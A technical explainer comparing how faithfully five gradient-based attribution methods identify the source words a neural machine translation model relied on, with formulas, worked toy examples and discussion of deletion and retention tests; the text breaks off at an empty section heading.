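# Comparing the Faithfulness of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation

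## Attribution maps in machine translation and what makes them faithful

Neural machine translation uses a neural network, trained on a large collection of sentences and their translations, to translate text. The network does not indicate which source words mattered for its translation. Attribution methods try to identify them by scoring how much each source word contributed to the output. Gradient-based methods compute this score from the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when the numbers that represent an input word change slightly.

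Five gradient-based methods are in common use. Saliency takes the size of the gradient. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the input. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input, and GradientShap does something similar with random points and random baselines. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* that these methods can explain the same prediction differently because they compute importance in different ways. Anyone using one needs to know whether its top-ranked words are the ones the model relied on.

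The most direct check is to remove those words and measure how much the translation worsens. No published study appears to have tested all five methods this way, so the answer has to rely on partial removal tests and less direct evidence.

### How the model produces a translation

The model first splits the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of learned numbers (512 of them in the translation models that Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained). Write the source tokens as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_J)$ and the target tokens, those of the translation, as $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The model produces the translation one token at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities at each step:

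$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix, meaning all the target tokens before position $t$.

Two networks share the work. The encoder turns the source embeddings into a sequence of vectors, each of which also carries information from the rest of the sentence. The decoder combines these vectors with the target prefix and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The link between the two is cross-attention. At step $t$ the decoder computes a weight for every source position and adds up the source vectors in proportion:

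$$z_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ come from the encoder's vector for source token $j$, the query $q_t$ comes from the decoder, and $d$ is the dimension of the key vector. The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Each decoder layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

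In ordinary use, the decoder chooses a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats. A researcher can also feed it a fixed target, such as a human reference translation, and record the probability the model assigns to each token. Training uses fixed targets in the same way, a method called teacher forcing.

Attributions depend on whether they are computed with the reference translation or the model's own output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, note that the reference token may differ from the model's prediction, so the scores may explain a word the model would not have predicted. The prefix also changes how much the model draws on the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this with layer-wise relevance propagation,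 which divides the whole output score among the inputs. The source had a larger share with model-generated prefixes than with reference prefixes, and that share was concentrated in fewer source tokens. With random sentences as prefixes, the source's share dropped sharply, even when the prefix was only one token long.

### Why the scores form a table

A text classifier makes one prediction, so an attribution method gives it one list of scores. A translation model makes $T$ predictions for a sentence, one per target token, and each has its own list. Together, these lists form an attribution map, a table with one score for each pair of source and target tokens.

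Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, a paper on the software library of that name, give an example. The multilingual model M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", and so turned "her" into "his" (*zijn*). These are the gradient-times-input scores for the three middle words of the Dutch sentence, with the target prefix included among the inputs:

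| Input token | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| teacher | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| loses | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| her | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| job | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| *prefix:* De | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| *prefix:* leraar | | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| *prefix:* verliest | | | 0.18 |

In the column for *zijn*, the source token "her" has the highest score and "teacher" has a score near zero. The Dutch noun *leraar*, which means a male teacher, has a score of 0.13. The model may have chosen a masculine pronoun to match the masculine noun it had just written, but someone who saw only the source rows would have no reason to consider this explanation.

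Every column depends on the prefix in this way. When Sarti and colleagues replaced *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht*, the probability of the next word, *verliest*, changed by 0.13 and the score of the noun before it changed by 0.09, even though the source sentence and the word being explained stayed the same. The source scores in that column changed by at most 0.01, but they could change more in other sentences.

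*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) reports that most interpretability work on translation scores only the source tokens. Such a map can rank the source tokens correctly without showing how much the source mattered compared with the prefix. Voita and colleagues found that the source's relative contribution shrinks as the translation gets longer, so leaving out the prefix matters more for the later columns.

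### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An attribution map is plausible to the extent that it highlights the tokens people would mark as relevant, and faithful to the extent that it highlights the tokens the model relied on.

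Even a full stop can affect how a system translates the rest of a sentence. In *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, Jwalapuram (2023) deleted the final punctuation mark from test sentences and ran both versions through the December 2022 versions of Google's, DeepL's and Microsoft's commercial systems. Microsoft's system translated "Ja... wir haben hier alle Schusswaffen." as "Yes... we all have firearms here." with the full stop and "Yes... we have all the firearms here." without it.

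The choice between the two translations depended on the full stop, but hardly any bilingual reader asked to mark the German words behind "we all have" would pick it. They would pick *wir*, *haben* and *alle*. A map with a high score for the full stop would therefore be faithful here, even though it would look like a mistake. If a map put all its weight on those three words, it would look right but leave out something the model used.

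Deleting a full stop substantially changed between 0.1% and 4.7% of the German translations, depending on the system, and 10% to 13% of the Japanese ones. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* reports a related effect in low-resource languages. In its 2022 experiments on the "period trick", translation into English scored slightly better with final punctuation for every language tested, and a missing mark sometimes led a model to produce Danish when the target was Kalaallisut.

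Human annotations cannot settle which method is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. Human labels also encode what the model *should* have done, but an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. Jacovi and Goldberg add that no method is likely to be perfectly faithful, and recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks. There is still no agreed way to do so. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

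### The deletion test and the retention test

Researchers can test faithfulness by intervening on the input. Removing the tokens a method ranks highest should hurt the output, and keeping only those tokens should preserve most of it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019), a benchmark of seven English text datasets, turned these two expectations into measures called comprehensiveness (a deletion test) and sufficiency (a retention test).

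Their formulas compare the probability of a classifier's predicted class before and after the intervention. Translation studies have used two counterparts, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe as a drop in log-probability and a change in the BLEU score of the output. Let $R_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked source tokens and $x \setminus R_k$ the source sentence without them. For a fixed translation $y$, the tests can take this form:

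$$\text{Deletion}_p = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \setminus R_k)$$

$$\text{Retention}_p = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid R_k)$$

For sentence-level quality, let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the translation that the model produces when it decodes freely, and let $Q$ be a quality score against a reference translation:

$$\text{Deletion}_Q = Q(\hat{y}(x)) - Q(\hat{y}(x \setminus R_k))$$

$$\text{Retention}_Q = Q(\hat{y}(x)) - Q(\hat{y}(R_k))$$

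A faithful ranking should score high on deletion and low on retention. The fixed and free versions can disagree. With a fixed translation, the correct earlier words stay in the prefix and may make up for a missing source token, whereas in free decoding an early error becomes part of the prefix for everything after it.

Deletion and retention scores are hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison, because a model's output usually gets worse whichever tokens are removed. On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset in ERASER, ranking tokens by simple gradients scored 0.059 on deletion, better than the 0.034 for random rankings. On retention, where lower is better, it scored 0.136, slightly worse than the 0.122 for random rankings. Both tests used the same model and data, so how well a method ranks can depend on which test a study runs.

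Both tests also require choosing a cut-off $k$. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over cuts at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on a single value. The tests also assume that each token contributes independently of the others. A separate problem is that they give the model sentences with missing tokens.

### BLEU and chrF

In translation studies, the quality score $Q$ is usually BLEU or chrF. Both measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

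BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each length from one to four it computes a precision $P_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and a repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

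where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ that of the reference. The penalty exists because precision alone would reward a very short, safe output. It bites hard: an output half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score. Removal of source tokens tends to shorten the output, so part of a fall in BLEU may come from length.

BLEU is a crude measure for single sentences. If the reference for the Dutch example is "De leraar verliest haar baan" and the output has *zijn* in place of *haar*, then four of the five words match, as do two of the four word pairs and one of the three triples, but neither of the two four-word sequences does. BLEU uses the geometric mean of these proportions, so the score is zero. Researchers avoid this by pooling the counts over a whole test set or adding a small smoothing term to the zero counts.

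chrF works on runs of characters, normally up to six, and so gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. It combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of the reference's character runs that the output contains:

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \cdot \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The usual setting is $\beta = 2$, which gives recall more weight than precision.

BLEU is much more sensitive than chrF to small changes. When Jwalapuram scored sentences against copies of themselves with one full stop added, BLEU fell by 6.7 to 9.7 points, depending on the language, and chrF by less than one. When the only change was a missing full stop, BLEU fell by 3.5 to 5.4 points and chrF by 0.6 to 1.6. A gap of a few BLEU points between two attribution methods is therefore weak evidence unless chrF also shows it.

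### Attention weights, value zeroing and prediction difference

Studies of the five gradient-based methods often include three others for comparison. The first is the attention weights $\alpha_{t,j}$, usually averaged over heads, which form a source-by-target table without further computation. A large weight can be misleading because it contributes little when the value vector is small. In the German–English models of Ferrando and Costa-jussà, much of the attention went to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark, and one of these had a value vector close to zero. Heavy attention to that token let the model draw on the target prefix and largely ignore the source. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example in which the attention weights for the English word "said" are nearly as large on the source full stop as on the French *dit*. A high attention weight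 on a full stop can therefore mean that the model took almost nothing from it, the reverse of the firearms example.

Value zeroing gets around this problem by intervention. It sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero, leaves the attention weights as they were, and measures how far the model's internal vector at position $i$ turns as a result:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

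where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the original vector and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ the one after the intervention.

Prediction difference removes a source token from the input and takes the change in the probability of the target token as its score:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x \setminus x_j)$$

Prediction difference is itself a deletion test on one token at a time, so it has an advantage over gradient-based methods whenever a study uses deletion to judge them.

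## How the five methods score an input token

All five methods explain one output number at a time. In translation, this number, $f(e)$, is usually the probability, or log probability, of one target token given a fixed target prefix. Here $e$ is all the numbers in the source embeddings, and $e_i$ is any one of them. With 512-dimensional embeddings, a 20-token sentence has 10,240 such numbers. Each method produces a score $a_i$ for every $e_i$, and a separate reduction rule combines each token's 512 scores into one.

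A small invented function makes the differences between the methods easy to see. Suppose a source sentence has three tokens, each with an embedding of a single number:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each $x_i$ is 1 if its token is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1.3 with all three tokens present and 0 with none. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ adds 1 to the output, and having both adds nothing more. The third token adds 0.3 regardless of the other two. A translation model could behave like this with the German *zwei Hunde* ("two dogs"), where the numeral and the noun ending both mark the plural and either might be enough to produce the English "-s".

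### Saliency and gradient-times-input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced saliency in 2013 to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. The score is the size of the gradient:

$$a_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(e)}{\partial e_i} \right|$$

Computing the score takes one forward pass for the output and one backward pass for all the gradients. Because the score uses the absolute value, it does not show whether the token raised or lowered the output.

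Gradient-times-input keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the input, at the same cost:

$$a_i = e_i \, \frac{\partial f(e)}{\partial e_i}$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) traces this method to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which also presented the first version of DeepLIFT. Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead credit a 2014 paper by Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas.

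Multiplying the gradient by the input can reverse a ranking. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose total value in ten years will be $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts invested. Saliency ranks the second investment higher because its gradient is 10, compared with 1.05 for the first. But if an investor starts with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, gradient-times-input ranks the first higher, because it produces \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000. Saliency is useful for finding where a small change would have the most effect. A deletion test measures what a token's presence contributed, which is closer to what gradient-times-input estimates.

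Ancona and colleagues therefore call gradient-times-input a "global" method and saliency a "local" one. Both are local in another sense, since they use the gradient at the actual input and nowhere else. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes gradient-times-input as a first-order Taylor approximation around a baseline of zero. In other words, it extends a straight line from the actual sentence down to zero embeddings and assumes that the model follows the line:

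$$f(e) - f(0) \approx \sum_i e_i \, \frac{\partial f(e)}{\partial e_i}$$

In the three-token example, the ReLU receives $-1$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, where it is flat, so the gradients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero. Saliency and gradient-times-input both give the scores $(0, 0, 0.3)$. According to the straight line, removing all three tokens would lower the output by 0.3, but it actually lowers the output by 1.3. Researchers call this gradient saturation. A feature's gradient is zero because the feature has already had its full effect on the output, so changing it slightly makes no difference.

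Gradient-times-input can also give an input a score much larger than its effect on the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single unit that computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, the output and the score are both zero. At $x = 10.1$, the output is only 0.1, but the score is 10.1.

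How much these problems matter depends on how often they occur. When Shrikumar and colleagues erased pixels from images of handwritten digits, gradient-times-input did about as well as integrated gradients, and they concluded that saturation and threshold jumps were uncommon on that data. That result is weak evidence about translation models, which are much larger and work on different inputs.

### Integrated gradients

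Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by using gradients from the whole way between a baseline $e'$ and the input $e$:

$$a_i = (e_i - e'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i} \, d\alpha$$

The model receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the actual sentence at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. The score of $e_i$ is its share of the change in output between the baseline and the sentence.

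In the three-token example, with a baseline of zero, all three values rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is 1 during the first half of the path, while the ReLU is active, and 0 during the second half, so its average is 0.5. The same is true for $x_2$. The gradient for $x_3$ is 0.3 throughout. The scores are therefore $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$, which add up to the full 1.3.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

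$$a_i \approx (e_i - e'_i) \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m} (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}$$

This takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output and increasing $m$ if they do not. In the example, 20 steps give a total of 1.2, which misses the 5% tolerance, whereas 100 steps give 1.28.

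The choice of baseline affects every score. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros. No real word has such an embedding, but they argue that zero reasonably represents no information because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Any number that is the same in the baseline and the input gets a score of zero, because $e_i - e'_i = 0$. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that, for the same reason, black pixels can never appear important when the baseline is an all-black image.

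In the original integrated gradients paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to Google's 2016 translation system, which used LSTM networks, an older design that reads a sentence one token at a time. They explained the probability of each target token, using a baseline that set every source embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. The system was "highly nonlinear", so they used 100 to 1,000 steps. When it translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, "and" received most of the score for *und*, and "morning" received most of the score for *Morgen*.

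They found that the results made intuitive sense, which is a judgment of plausibility. They did not remove the highlighted words or compare the map with one from another method. Their baseline also meant that the start and end markers always scored zero, so the map could not show whether the system relied on them.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but without following a path. It runs the model once on the baseline and once on the sentence, recording the activation of every unit in both runs. A single backward pass then divides the difference in output among the inputs.

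For this backward pass, Shrikumar and colleagues replace gradients with multipliers. Let $\Delta$ stand for the difference between the two runs. In a linear layer the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinear unit with one input $u$ and output $v$, their rescale rule uses the average slope between the two runs:

$$m_{u \to v} = \frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u}$$

Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as gradients do:

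$$m_{e_i \to f} = \sum_j m_{e_i \to v_j} \, m_{v_j \to f}, \qquad a_i = (e_i - e'_i) \, m_{e_i \to f}$$

In the three-token example, the input to the ReLU changes from 1 at the baseline to $-1$ at the sentence, and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore $(0 - 1)/(-1 - 1) = 0.5$. The token $x_1$ enters the ReLU with a weight of $-1$, and the ReLU's output enters $f$ with a weight of $-1$, so the score of $x_1$ is $(-1)(0.5)(-1) = 0.5$. DeepLIFT gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$, the same scores as integrated gradients.

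The rescale rule can overlook a token when the output depends on two tokens together. For example, if $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the input is $(1, 3)$ and the baseline is zero, removing either token reduces the output from 1 to 0. But the rescale rule, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients all give $x_1$ full credit and $x_2$ none, because the gradient for the larger value is always zero. If two source words form an idiom and the model's output depends on both, these methods could overlook one of them.

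Shrikumar and colleagues also proposed RevealCancel, a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each token half the credit here. They got their best results on handwritten digits with RevealCancel and worse results when they used the rescale rule in some layers instead, so their experiment only weakly supports the rescale version.

### GradientShap

GradientShap builds on the expected gradients of Erion and colleagues, in which both the baseline and the point on the path are random:

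$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{e' \sim B,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (e_i - e'_i) \, \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i} \right]$$

Here $B$ is the distribution of baselines and $U(0,1)$ means that every point between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The version in Captum, a software library of attribution methods, adds random noise to the input, draws a baseline, picks a random point between the two and computes the gradient there. It repeats this $n$ times and averages the results, which takes $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes. The scores explain the difference between the output for this sentence and the average output for the baselines.

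A small number of draws can produce the wrong ranking. In the three-token example, take zero as the only baseline and add no noise. Each draw has an even chance of landing in the first half of the path, where the gradient for $x_1$ is 1, and otherwise the gradient is 0. After five draws, the score of $x_1$ is the number of hits divided by five. It falls below the 0.3 of $x_3$ if there are no hits or only one, which has a probability of

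$$\frac{1 + 5}{2^5} = \frac{6}{32} \approx 19\%$$

The score of $x_2$ comes from the same draws, so it also falls, and $x_3$ ranks first. With 20 draws, the probability of this is about 2%. Integrated gradients with five evenly spaced steps gives $x_1$ a score of 0.4 and ranks the tokens correctly every time.

GradientShap is named after SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over every order in which the inputs could be added. According to Captum, GradientShap approximates these values only if the input features are independent and their effects simply add up. Neither assumption suits a sentence, where words depend on one another. According to the SHAP library's documentation, integrated gradients values are "a bit different from SHAP values", but the difference can be large. In the $\min$ example with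 a single zero baseline, GradientShap converges to $(1, 0)$, while the Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated features. In one test, they set the features with the largest absolute scores to their average values. Expected gradients scored 0.897 (higher is better), integrated gradients 0.872, plain gradients 0.729 and a random ranking 0.400. When they removed only features with positive scores, plain gradients did little better than random, probably because the sign of a gradient alone does not show whether a feature raised the output. Expected and integrated gradients both did well, and the gap between them was small compared with their lead over plain gradients.

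### Completeness and implementation invariance

Researchers often compare these methods by formal properties, or axioms. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(e) - f(e')$$

Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however differently they are built inside.

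| Method | What the score measures | Passes per target token | Completeness | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Effect of a tiny change in the embedding | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | Yes |
| Gradient-times-input | Straight-line estimate of the effect of the embedding compared with zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the output difference from one baseline | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | Yes | Yes |
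| DeepLIFT (rescale) | The same share, estimated from two runs | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes, unless the network multiplies activations | No |
| GradientShap | Share of the output difference from an average baseline | $n$ forward, $n$ backward | On average over many draws | On average over many draws |

This computation produces one column of an attribution map. For a translation of 20 tokens, saliency needs 20 backward passes, and integrated gradients with 300 steps needs 6,000. Removing one token at a time, as prediction difference does, can take little computation for a sentence. With a fixed translation, one forward pass gives the probability of every target token, so the whole map for a 20-token source sentence needs only 21 forward passes. Ancona and colleagues describe removing one feature at a time as much slower than gradient-based methods, which is true for images with thousands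 of pixels.

The entries for GradientShap hold only on average over many random draws. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) lists both properties as lost when expected gradients uses a single draw. If Captum's version adds noise to the input, even the average total may not exactly match the difference for the original sentence.

DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance because average slopes do not obey the ordinary chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

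$$\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \operatorname{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both models return zero when $x_1$ is below 1 and use the same expression for larger values. At the input $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first and $(2, -1)$ for the second. Each pair sums to the correct total, but DeepLIFT divides that total differently for two models that compute the same function.

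Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated errors of the attribution method from errors of the model and side effects of altering the input. The axioms rule out some bad behaviour, but they do not establish that a ranking is faithful. For example, a rule that always assigned the whole output difference to the first source token would satisfy both completeness and implementation invariance. Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, reports that later work also found counterexamples to the original, stronger claims that only integrated gradients satisfies a given set of axioms. The paper offers four new sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies.

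### When the methods give the same scores

If a model is linear, gradient-times-input gives the same scores as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, because the slope is the same everywhere. Ancona and colleagues found that this nearly held for a shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context. Saliency can still rank the inputs of a linear model differently, as the investment example shows.

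Hesse and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that multiplying the whole input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, for some $k$ of at least 1. The gradient at $\alpha e$ is then $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $e$, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline becomes

$$a_i = e_i \, \frac{\partial f(e)}{\partial e_i} \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1} \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k} \, e_i \, \frac{\partial f(e)}{\partial e_i}$$

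The two methods then produce the same ranking, and for $k = 1$ the same scores. A network of linear layers and ReLUs meets the condition with $k = 1$ if its layers add no constants, called biases, to their results. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also equals gradient-times-input in such a network. The constant 1 inside the ReLU of the three-token example is a bias, which allows the function to flatten out and the methods to disagree. Translation transformers usually have biases and contain softmax and layer normalisation, so this result does not apply to them.

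DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in a wider range of cases. If a network has only one nonlinear unit between input and output, as in the example, DeepLIFT's average slope equals the average gradient that integrated gradients computes along the path. With several nonlinear layers, the two can differ because DeepLIFT averages each layer's slope separately and multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes. Ancona and colleagues still found a very high correlation between the two methods in most of the networks they tested. The exception was an LSTM network, in which gates multiply one activation by another.

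GradientShap converges to integrated gradients as the number of draws grows if it uses one fixed baseline and no noise. Both *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) derive this from the formula. The latter adds that with a wider range of baselines, the scores explain the gap between the input and an average baseline instead of a particular one. A difference between the two methods in a translation study may therefore come from the baselines, the noise or the number of draws.

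### Why transformers cause trouble for DeepLIFT

Attention multiplies activations, which is the operation that caused trouble in the LSTM network. The decoder multiplies an attention weight $\alpha$ by a value $v$, and both depend on the source sentence. The rescale rule covers only units with a single input. If the software uses the ordinary gradient for the product, the contributions of the two factors are $v\,\Delta\alpha$ and $\alpha\,\Delta v$. The actual change in the product is

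$$\Delta(\alpha v) = v\,\Delta\alpha + \alpha\,\Delta v - \Delta\alpha\,\Delta v$$

The contributions therefore differ from the correct total by $\Delta\alpha\,\Delta v$, so DeepLIFT loses completeness. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and a value from 0 to 1. The product rises by 0.8, but the contributions add up to $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. Computing the attention weights involves the same kind of product, between queries and keys.

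The softmax that turns scores into attention weights is a further difficulty. Each weight depends on the scores of all the source tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the derivatives of a weight $s_j$ with respect to the scores $u_i$:

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial u_i} = \begin{cases} s_j (1 - s_j) & i = j \\ -s_j s_i & i \neq j \end{cases}$$

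The rescale rule needs a single ratio of output change to input change, which does not exist when many inputs change at once. Ancona and colleagues note that the original DeepLIFT paper did not cover nonlinear operations with several inputs and that its public code used the ordinary gradient for them. This brings back saturation, because when a token's attention weight is 0.99, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's own score is only 0.0099.

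For the softmax at the model's output, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score that enters it, because probabilities stop rising near 1 and the contributions then have to add up to a fixed total. They also suggest subtracting the average contribution across all output classes, which in a translation model are the tokens of the vocabulary.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the two components that stop gradient-times-input from preserving the total score from one layer to the next. Layer normalisation, which transformers apply repeatedly, subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. If we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero, scaling the whole vector up or down does not change the result, so the gradient-times-input scores for that layer add up to zero however large the output is.

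Integrated gradients remains complete in theory, but layer normalisation can make the integral harder to estimate. If a model normalised its embeddings directly, shrinking them towards zero would barely change the output until they were very close to zero. Most of the change would occur in a tiny part of the path, and evenly spaced steps could miss it. Transformers add position information to the embeddings, which should reduce this effect. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference in output would reveal the problem.

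Because of these difficulties, researchers have modified the backward pass. *XAI for Transformers* treats attention weights and the normalising factor as constants, then applies gradient-times-input as usual. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that changes to product, normalisation and activation layers are enough to reproduce several propagation methods with gradient-times-input.

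*Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), a study of the language model BERT, had to rewrite DeepLIFT's backward pass because the available software could not handle the model's attention modules. It chose DeepLIFT partly because Ancona and colleagues had found that it approximates integrated gradients quickly. However, Ancona and colleagues also advise against this form of DeepLIFT when features interact by multiplication, as they do in attention. DeepLIFT scores from two translation studies may also differ simply because their software handled attention differently.

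### Removing tokens from the example

The three-token example shows how much a deletion test can depend on the number of tokens removed. Setting a token to zero removes it. Gradient-times-input ranks $x_3$ first, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ tied at zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT put $x_1$ and $x_2$ first and $x_3$ last. The tied tokens are interchangeable, so the order between them does not affect the results:

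| Test | Loss of output, gradient-times-input | Loss of output, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top token | 0.3 | 0 |
| Delete the top two | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Keep only the top token | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Keep only the top two | 0 | 0.3 |

In the deletion test, a higher loss is better. Gradient-times-input scores better when one token is deleted, because deleting $x_1$ leaves $x_2$, which serves the same function. Integrated gradients scores better when two tokens are deleted, because then neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is left. Averaging over the two cut-offs would favour integrated gradients by 0.5 to 0.3 and hide this reversal. In the retention test, where a lower loss is better, the ranking at each cut-off is the opposite.

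No ranking can be best at both cut-offs of the deletion test, because $x_3$ is the most damaging single deletion but is not in the most damaging pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Prediction difference has the same limitation, since it gives $(0, 0, 0.3)$ and so agrees with gradient-times-input.

Ancona and colleagues observed a similar reversal in a real network. They removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, once in the order given by integrated gradients and once in the order given by single-pixel removal. The single-pixel order had the larger effect at first, but the integrated gradients order overtook it after about 20 pixels. They attributed this to many pixels in the centre of the image mattering together but hardly at all on their own.

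They then tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing any set of $n$ features. A method satisfies what they call sensitivity-$n$ if the scores in every such set add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. They prove that none of the methods they studied, which include gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, can do this for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature is not enough to describe how features interact. In their experiments, single-feature removal was best at finding the few most important features, but they recommend integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for measuring the joint effect of many. A translation study that deletes only one or two words therefore favours methods that score each word in isolation, especially when the source sentence repeats information.

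## From gradient vectors to a ranked list of source tokens

A deletion test needs one ordered list of source tokens, but a gradient-based method produces a vector for each pair of source and target tokens. For a 20-token sentence, a 20-token translation and 512-dimensional embeddings, that is 204,800 numbers. To get a list, a researcher has to reduce each vector to one number, decide whether to merge the pieces of a split word, and combine the scores for the different target tokens. Each of these steps can change which token comes first, so a deletion test evaluates these choices along with the method.

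### Reducing each vector to one number

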